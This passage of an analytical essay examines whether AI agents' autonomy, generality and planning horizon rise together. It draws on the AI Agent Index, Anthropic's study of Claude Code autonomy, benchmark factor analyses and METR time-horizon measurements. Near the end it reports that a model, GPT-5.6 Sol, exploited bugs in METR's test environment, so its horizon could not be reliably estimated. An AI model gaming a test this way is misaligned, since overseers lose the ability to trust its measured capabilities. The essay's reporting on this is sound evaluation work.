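The correlation in the catalogue is about half its true size, even though the link in the market is as strong as before and the cataloguer has made no mistake. Much of the original correlation came from the contrast between products that were low on both dimensions and products that were high on both, and the catalogue leaves out the low ones. A stricter catalogue, limited to products at least one standard deviation above average on both dimensions, would include about 6% of all products and show a correlation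 of 0.18.

Even a correlation of 0.27 would be hard to detect in a catalogue of 30 products. In samples of that size, the measured correlation would typically fall anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a reader could easily conclude either that the dimensions were unrelated or that they were strongly linked.

Separate thresholds like these can't produce a correlation between independent dimensions, but selecting on a combination of the dimensions can. Suppose a catalogue includes only popular products, and customers like both breadth and autonomy. A narrow product then has to be very autonomous to get in, which makes the two dimensions negatively correlated among the listed products. If the dimensions are independent and the catalogue keeps the products whose sum is above average, that correlation is about −0.47. The effect is probably weaker in the Index, which uses popularity, measured by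 searches or by stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but also lets a product qualify through its developer's valuation or standing.

The obvious remedy is to rate narrow and general agents on the same scale and leave breadth out of the criteria for inclusion. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a way to score the code that runs an agent for the impact the agent can have and the oversight it gets, without running the agent. That should work as well for a parcel-sorting program as for a general assistant, provided the rater can see the code. But Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of their 30 agents were fully closed source.

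### Are autonomy levels rising "in parallel"?

Staufer and colleagues make one claim about change over time, on the website of *The AI Agent Index*, where they write that agent releases are accelerating and that autonomy levels are "rising in parallel". The site's *Further Details* page for 2025 supports this with the number of agents that were released or received major agentic updates in 2024 and 2025 (24 of 30), and with the autonomy levels of browser and enterprise agents.

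Neither measures autonomy over time, which would require ratings from at least two dates. The raters assessed each product once, as it stood at the end of 2025. Plotting the ratings against release dates wouldn't solve this. ChatGPT came out in 2022 and gained its agentic features later, so its rating reflects abilities the original chatbot didn't have.

The claim may still be true. Enterprise platforms appeared later than chat agents, and the agents customers deploy on them run at higher levels, so the average level probably rose as these platforms entered the market. This could happen without any single product becoming more autonomous. In the table of four agents above, the highest levels in order of release are 4, 4, 5 and 4, and the rater who gave the 5 doubted it.

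The 2024 edition of the Index may overstate the acceleration in releases. About half of its 67 systems came out in the second half of 2024, but a catalogue compiled late that year will tend to miss products that failed earlier and disappeared. Even if autonomy did rise along with the number of releases, this would be little evidence that it rose with generality or planning horizon, because the Index doesn't track either over time.

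### How much autonomy people use

A product's rating describes what its design allows, but users may choose much less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses real-world use, covering millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that reach Anthropic's models through its public programming interface (API).

One measure was turn length, or how long Claude Code works before it stops. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, reports that the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

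The run lengths also grew smoothly. If better models had been the main cause, the lengths should have jumped whenever Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic believes that several factors contributed and concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

Trust appears to be one of those factors. *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (gu-log, 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This gives the agent more autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, but less than L5, where the user can't step in. Some of the difference may be selection, since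 people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff suggest instead that autonomy is linked to capability. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Two trends over five months at one company can't show that one caused the other, but they are consistent with capability limiting how much autonomy is useful and people deciding how close to that limit to go. In that case, autonomy could rise without any gain in capability, but only up to the limit.

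Anthropic warns, in a passage that Ftrain quotes, against using METR's task time horizon to measure the gap between the ceiling and actual use. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, about half of the time, tasks that take a human nearly five hours, while even the longest Claude Code runs lasted well under an hour. But METR's figure measures how long the tasks take a human, not how long the model runs, and in METR's tests no users interrupt the model or keep it waiting for answers.

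The study provides less evidence about generality. agentlab-fun's *Anthropic Research* reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of all agent activity, so a model that can discuss almost anything does much of its unsupervised work in one field. This fits the idea that people grant autonomy where they can check the results, as programmers can by running the code. However, Anthropic didn't rate the breadth of individual deployments.

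A later update to Claude Code shows how quickly a company can change an agent's autonomy in actual use. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). In this mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) does most of the checking that users previously did. Enterprise and cloud customers kept the old default at first, so their administrators had time to review the change. For some weeks, the same coding agent had a different default level of autonomy depending on the customer's plan. Its rating in the Index wouldn't change, because L1–L4 already covers both defaults.

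## Do benchmark scores reveal one general ability or a separate agentic one?

The AI Agent Index rates finished products, most of which run on a few families of language models. Benchmarks test the models themselves, using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. Some, such as GPQA, consist of graduate-level science questions. Agentic benchmarks require the model to work through many steps with tools. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, it fixes real software bugs. If the models that do best on agentic benchmarks also do best on other benchmarks, agentic skill rises with general ability. The two can vary separately if different models often lead on each kind.

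Benchmarks cover only part of agenticness, though. They measure capability, not the autonomy a developer grants. Agentic benchmarks don't isolate goal-directedness either, because the test supplies the goal and a model can fail from a lack of either skill or persistence.

### How principal component analysis works

Benchmark scores can be put in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component in principal component analysis (PCA) is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. Each later component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

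If all $p$ benchmarks have the same spread, and every pair has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component weights them equally. Its share of the total variance is

$$\frac{1+(p-1)r}{p}.$$

If twelve benchmarks were uncorrelated, each principal component would account for 1/12 of the variance, or about 8%. If every pair correlated at 0.79, the first component would account for 81%.

When the first component has only positive weights, every later component must have both positive and negative weights, or it would overlap with the first. A negative weight on mathematics in a later component therefore means that models scoring high on that component tend to be worse at mathematics than their general level suggests. It doesn't show that agentic training damages mathematical skill.

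PCA finds components even in random data, so analysts use *parallel analysis* to decide which ones are meaningful. They run PCA on a random table of the same shape and keep only the components that explain more variance than their random counterparts.

### A general component and "Claudiness"

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of the research institute Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30. GPQA's hardest set had a weight of 0.30 and SWE-bench Verified had 0.23, so fixing software counted towards the general component almost as much as answering science questions.

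The second component was only borderline significant in the parallel analysis. These were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
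| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest mathematics problems | −0.26 |

The four agentic benchmarks make up just over half of this component (their squared weights add up to 0.54). It looks like an agentic ability that varies separately from general ability, though Burnham thinks it reflects Anthropic's decision to focus on agentic coding. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so he calls it "Claudiness".

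Because Anthropic's models are at one end of the scale, the scores can't show whether the component measures agentic ability in general or the way Anthropic trains its models. Either way, a developer can apparently make models that are at least modestly better at agentic tasks than their general ability predicts.

The exact weights are less reliable. Burnham filled gaps in the table with estimates from the five most similar models, which may make the scores look more regular than they are. Later components also tend to change depending on which models are in the table. *BenchScope* (2026) analyzed a coding benchmark and found that only the first two components reappeared across different subsets of models.

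### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmarks agree so much, Epoch AI summarises them in a single number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in it. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced, resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, then chooses the values that best fit

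$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

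The ECI assumes a single ability, so it can't be used to detect a second one. According to Burnham, the index predicts most benchmark scores well, which supports the assumption. But this evidence covers only systems that can take the tests, which excludes narrow systems such as AlphaGo and Waymo's cars, so it can't show that AI capability as a whole has one dimension. Epoch AI also warns that even a very capable specialised model may get a low ECI.

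The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, adding a batch of hard coding benchmarks tilts it towards models that are good at coding. Designers also tend to build benchmarks that distinguish between current models, so if those models differ mainly in agentic skill, the "general" scale will gradually become more agentic.

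### How release dates inflate correlations

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how each benchmark ranks the models. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

Epoch AI reports 17 benchmarks in its summary but 15 in its description of the analysis, where it also lists the 0.68 and 0.79 in the opposite order. Some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common, and with five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. The analysis grouped benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with no separate agentic category, so the small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is little evidence of whether agentic benchmarks measure a distinct ability.

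Release dates are a bigger problem. Suppose eight models take a knowledge test and a computer-use test, with these invented scores:

| Model | Released | Knowledge | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 40% | 8% |
| B | 2023 | 45% | 14% |
| C | 2023 | 50% | 5% |
| D | 2023 | 55% | 11% |
| E | 2025 | 80% | 53% |
| F | 2025 | 83% | 65% |
| G | 2025 | 86% | 47% |
| H | 2025 | 89% | 59% |

If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, the rank correlation is

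$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Among the four models from 2023, the squared rank differences are 1, 4, 4 and 1, so $\rho = 1 - 60/60 = 0$. For the 2025 models, $\rho$ is also 0. So within either year, a model's knowledge score does not predict its rank at computer use. But across all eight models, the squared differences sum to 20, and $\rho = 1 - 120/504 \approx 0.76$, slightly above Epoch AI's median. Adding four models from 2021 with the same pattern would raise it to 0.90.

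Epoch AI acknowledges the effect and gives METR's time horizons as an example, because those cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order.

A high correlation across years therefore doesn't show that a company releasing a model today must raise both skills.

### Correlations after adjusting for date

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove the effect of dates, using the scores of 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks, four of which test multi-step or professional work. Before any adjustment, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79 and the first principal component explained 79% of the variance, close to the 81% given by the formula above.

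Zhu then used factor analysis, which is similar to PCA but counts only the variance that benchmarks share. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of this shared variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Subtracting each benchmark's trend over time lowered the factor's share to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so release dates might account for almost none of the factor's share or for a large part of it.

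After the adjustment, parallel analysis still found only one factor. When Zhu made the analysis produce three factors, an agentic one appeared, and all four work benchmarks belonged mainly to it. But AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, was more closely tied to this factor than two of the work benchmarks were. The agentic factor also correlated at 0.67 with a factor for physics and hard reasoning, so the two are far from independent.

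Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. Using three factors instead of a single average raised the explained variance on the work benchmarks from 77% to 81%. The gain was about as large on the other eight benchmarks, and it disappeared with a different type of prediction method. The scores probably reflect more than one ability, but these results are weak evidence that the extra one is agentic.

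Other analyses also find one dominant dimension. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models, and 77% after the time trend was removed. In a smaller set of tests, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among later ones, which could mean that models are becoming more specialised. However, the later group has only four models, and neither of Krakauer's sets of tests included an agentic benchmark.

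### Can ordinary tests predict agentic scores?

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how well ordinary questions predict agentic performance. It selected about 100 questions from 19 non-agentic benchmarks and used them to predict 14 models' scores on four agentic benchmarks. The predictions were off by less than 4 percentage points on average for models left out of the fitting, and they identified the better of two models about 85% of the time.

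This suggests that agentic and ordinary tests draw on much the same abilities, but the release-date problem applies here too. The 19 benchmarks contain nearly 60,000 questions, and any question that newer models get right and older ones get wrong would help predict agentic scores, whatever its subject.

*APTBench* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that general benchmark scores poorly predict agentic performance. This is possibly because many models had similar scores on the general benchmarks, while their scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from around 20 to over 60. As with the AI Agent Index's entry thresholds, a narrow range of scores can hide a correlation. *APTBench* also notes that a few models did well on every agentic benchmark, which would fit a distinct agentic ability.

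Model rankings on *AgentVQA* (2026), which tests the visual skills agents need, correlated at between 0.44 and 0.67 with rankings on three ordinary benchmarks. Its spatial planning section correlated at 0.90 with an interactive benchmark on physical tasks, though this higher figure may reflect the shared subject as much as the fact that both tests are agentic. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found only weak links between ordinary tests of reading long texts and agentic tasks, especially coding and tool use, but it compared just ten models.

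### Three factors, one factor, four axes

Before agentic benchmarks were common, researchers disagreed about how many abilities benchmark scores reveal. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) in the scores of 29 models, while David Ilić found one general factor in a different set of models and tests. Burnell's factors were correlated with each other, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning and 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

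The ADeLe Team, which rates test questions by the abilities they demand, attributes such disagreements to changing sets of models and narrow sets of tests. Factor analysis detects only abilities on which the tested models differ. If every model in a generation can use a web browser, or none can, browsing won't show up as a factor, however important it is. The team promotes its own method as an alternative, but its criticism is still valid. The agentic component in Burnham's data may exist partly because, at the time, some companies had trained their models for agentic work and others hadn't.

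A version of the ECI from September 2026 replaces the single capability with four. It also includes human groups, from average people to committees of experts, as if they were models. The expected score of test-taker $m$ on benchmark $b$ is roughly

$$g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve used in the ECI, $\theta_{mk}$ are the four abilities, $a_{bk}$ is how much each ability counts for the benchmark, $d_b$ is its difficulty and $g_b$ is the score from guessing. Strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another.

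The designers named the four axes after the benchmarks that fit each one best: Fluid Intelligence, Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, Agentic Capabilities, and Legacy QA (older question-answering tests). Long tasks, such as those in SWE-Bench Pro, define the agentic axis. The four-axis model predicted held-out scores much better than a single-axis model did. This is stronger evidence for a separate agentic ability than Burnham's borderline component.

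Only 6% of the table of scores is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the statistical model settled on two different sets of axes. The designers therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at every skill, and nudged each release in a model family above the one before it. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same axes. Four of them still placed 18 older or smaller models differently, as well as the human groups, whose positions differed mostly on the agentic axis.

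The second assumption makes it harder to tell whether abilities rise together, because it produces some of the joint rise itself. The human groups also help to separate the axes, since most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science hard, while the reverse is true of many models. Legacy QA partly distinguishes older models from newer ones, because the benchmarks that define it most clearly have no scores for models released after mid-2024.

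### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Burnham offers two explanations for the dominance of the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that each take separate work, but developers fund work on all of them because customers want them all.

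Benchmark scores would look much the same whether models had one general ability or separate skills that each developer trained with equal effort. Suppose three companies each train a model on ten unrelated skills. The first company puts one unit of effort into each skill, the second puts in two, and the third puts in three. If scores rise with effort, the companies will rank in the same order on all ten benchmarks, with a perfect rank correlation, although no skill helps any other. Adjusting for release date wouldn't remove this correlation if the three models came out on the same day.

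Whether the link between scientific and agentic skills is contingent or deep matters for a safety plan. If it is contingent, arising from commercial choices about training, a developer could build a strong scientific adviser with weak agentic skills by not paying for agentic training. If it is deep, improving the adviser would also improve its agentic skills, and the developer would have to find a way to limit them.

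Burnham sees examples of both the contingent and the deep view in the history of AI. AlphaGo fits the contingent view because it was superhuman at one game and useless for anything else. Early large language models fit the deep view because they learned to predict text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. He counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, although that training could also improve skills it doesn't target.

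Burnham suggests testing the two explanations with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has trained on. In a deep world, a model's general capability should predict its score on that benchmark, and in a contingent world it should predict little. The test would work best on models released at about the same time. But outsiders don't know what developers train on, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model. He also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when top models do badly on them, which would make the best-known unusual tests look like evidence for the contingent view.

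## Does planning horizon lengthen as general capability rises?

Models that do better on general benchmarks can also complete longer tasks, and the relationship is strong. Most of the evidence comes from METR's task time horizon, which is only a rough guide to planning horizon. A model can get further through a long task by making fewer mistakes, without planning further ahead.

### How METR computes a time horizon

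*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 software tasks. One of the shortest is to spot which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds). A long one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours).

The researchers first timed skilled professionals who were new to the project as they attempted the tasks. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempt times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks with no human attempts, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

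Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, with scaffolding that let it take actions. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, success meant reaching a threshold based on human performance.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, $p$, to the task's length, $t$:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

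The chance of success is 50% when $t = h$, so $h$ is the model's 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Since $\sigma(z) = 0.8$ when $z = \ln 4$, the 80% horizon is

$$t_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. The curve also predicts that it will complete about 23% of eight-hour tasks. Because both horizons come from a single curve, a few surprising failures on short tasks can flatten it and shorten the 80% horizon a lot.

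### Long tasks without long plans

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean two hours of unsupervised work.

METR chooses tasks whose steps depend on one another. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because many people could divide them up. Its typical example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. A model has to remember what it has tried, but it may need very little foresight, because it can deal with each problem as it comes up. Perseverance's navigation software similarly drives for hours while planning only the next few metres.

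In other long tasks, a bad early choice, such as building a program around an unsuitable database, causes problems many steps later. METR's score doesn't show how much a success depended on planning ahead.

Failures are more informative. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 63 failed attempts by two older OpenAI models, a GPT-4 version and o1, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
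|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Poor planning accounted for at most 13% of GPT-4's failures and 19% of o1's. o1's clearest improvement was that it rarely repeated an action that had failed. Half of its failures came from giving up, which looks more like a lack of persistence than of foresight. The sample is small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones.

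Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to reliability, adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Better reasoning probably helps a model plan, but the other three could lengthen its time horizon without making it better at planning ahead.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a task takes $n$ steps, that a model gets each step right with probability $q$, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of finishing is $q^n$, so the 50% horizon in steps is

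$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln q}.$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% horizon of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has a 50% horizon of 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the horizon ten times as long, although the model may plan no further ahead. A model that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors also reaches 693 steps.

This gives general capability a plausible route to longer horizons, since a model that is slightly more accurate at everything would gain a lot on long tasks. It also makes a prediction that METR's data can test. If the error rate per step is constant, the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is always

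$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

The measured ratio of 80% to 50% horizons is lower than a constant error rate would produce. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That is a ratio of 0.09. A constant error rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes.

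The likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each task that takes people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, it would succeed all six times on only about 1.6% of them.

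For example, suppose a model gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 95% on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 10 steps and to 50% at about 57, which lowers the ratio to 0.17. So accumulated errors probably explain only part of why long tasks are hard. A long task is also more likely to need a skill that the model lacks.

### The latest horizons

METR's 50% horizons have grown from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about one working week for GPT-6 Astra in late 2026. The recent figures are much less certain than the early ones because METR ran short of hard enough tasks.

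METR (2026) tried to fix this in January by expanding its set from 170 to 228 tasks and increasing the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. New models soon outgrew the larger set too. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that human completion times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured.

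When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR therefore reported Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours". GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, and its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR handled the cheating. METR considers none of those estimates reliable.

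METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on November 20, 2026, with new results for public models. The new set includes much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra comes from a report by The Information, as summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

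That is faster than earlier estimates. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Dror Poleg's dashboard, which uses METR's data up to April 2026, shows METR's fitted doubling time as about 188 days over all years and about 129 days since 2023.

METR's estimates of doubling time are more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift all models' horizons together, so the trend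 would stay mostly intact.

Some doublings of the time horizon also take more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent speed-up more impressive, since it happened in the range where each doubling takes more skill.

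### Predicting the horizon from general capability

Epoch AI's work on combining benchmarks gives the most direct comparison between horizons and general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* scores models' capability, $C$, on a different scale from the ECI. Its researchers used about 60% of the models with METR results to fit a line between $C$ and the logarithm of the horizon, and tested the line on the rest. It had an $R^2$ of 0.85, so capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in log horizons. The fitted relation, in minutes, is

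$$\text{horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}.$$

A gain of 0.19 in $C$ doubles the horizon. The best models gained about 0.55 a year, which implies a doubling about every four months. The paper's main text gives five months, but a footnote and the formula both give four.

The combined score predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks. Eighteen benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data for a comparison, and their median $R^2$ was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, which tests software skills much like those METR tests, had a negative $R^2$, meaning it predicted worse than giving every model the average horizon. These results support the idea that horizon depends on broad ability. However, some comparisons used very few models, and FrontierMath's $R^2$ of 0.97 is based on only about ten.

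Later predictions used ECI-style scores. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. By that rule, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would correspond to a 16-fold increase. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used Anthropic's version of the index to predict horizons for Mythos Preview before METR published its result.

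The predictions can be compared with METR's measurements:

| Model | Horizon | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 50% | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 50% | 40.3 hours | at least 16 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | 5.5 hours | about 4 hours |

The predictions for o3 and GPT-5 come from the formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and the measured 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is Naam's reading of METR's chart. The errors for GPT-5 and for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon are 32% and 38%, or less than half a doubling, which is good for a measure that has grown by a factor of thousands. But the researchers may have used o3 and GPT-5 to fit the formula, and the 50% prediction for Mythos Preview was beyond what METR could measure at the time. AB Statistical Consulting reports an $R^2$ above 0.99 for the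 50% horizon, but successive models from one company tend to improve at everything, so a close fit isn't surprising.

All these fits cover models from different years, so release dates inflate them just as they inflate the correlations between benchmarks. It is possible to estimate how much of the fit would survive among models released close together. If the prediction errors stay the same size while the log horizons vary less, then

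$$R^2_{\text{group}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{V_{\text{all}}}{V_{\text{group}}},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the log horizons. Suppose the models released in one season have half the spread (standard deviation) of the full set. Then $V_{\text{all}}/V_{\text{group}} = 4$, and an $R^2$ of 0.85 drops to 0.40. With a third of the spread it falls to −0.35, and guessing the group's average for each model would work better than using its capability score.

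The real spread may well be that small. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 capability units of each other, so the formula predicts that their horizons differ by at most a factor of about 2.1. The uncertainty in a single model's measured horizon can be much larger: the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end. Capability scores can therefore be used to predict that GPT-5 should manage much longer tasks than GPT-4, but they are a poor guide to which of two rival models from the same month will manage longer tasks.

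Claude Opus 4.5 is a case where the relation between capability and planning horizon may not hold. It set a record for the 50% horizon, but The Decoder describes its 80% horizon as about the same as that of older models. If higher capability always lengthened horizons, it would have led on both measures. Some of the difference may be noise, though, because the older task set had few long tasks.

### One model, many horizons

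General capability does not fully determine a model's horizon, which also varies by field. METR found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model's horizon in software is therefore a poor estimate of how long a task it could complete in law or medicine.

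Even within AI research, agents' success rates differ widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports from internal data that agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. The tasks may also have differed in length, so the gaps may not come only from the kind of work.

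Agents' success rate at OpenAI still rose at each task length. From March to October 2026, it went from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. METR's 3.6-month doubling time would give almost a fourfold increase over that period, so the two trends might be compatible.

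Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons predicted from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that benchmark horizons badly overstate what models can do in real research.

Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for people new to a project, while a company's own researchers already know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers to fix the same issues. Dividing the 33-fold gap at OpenAI by those numbers leaves a factor of about 2 to 7. Some of that could be prediction error, since Naam compares the company data with horizons estimated from the ECI. The rest is probably because real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues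 found that models did worse on tasks without these features, even at the same length, but improved on them at a similar rate.

Models do worst at tasks that require open-ended judgment. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's explanation is that developers have driven gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

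Many decisions with distant consequences are hard to check. A researcher who chooses a question to work on may wait a year to learn whether it was a good choice. A model could complete week-long programming tasks and still make such choices poorly, so evidence from software may overstate how far ahead models can plan in other fields.

### Tests that run for weeks

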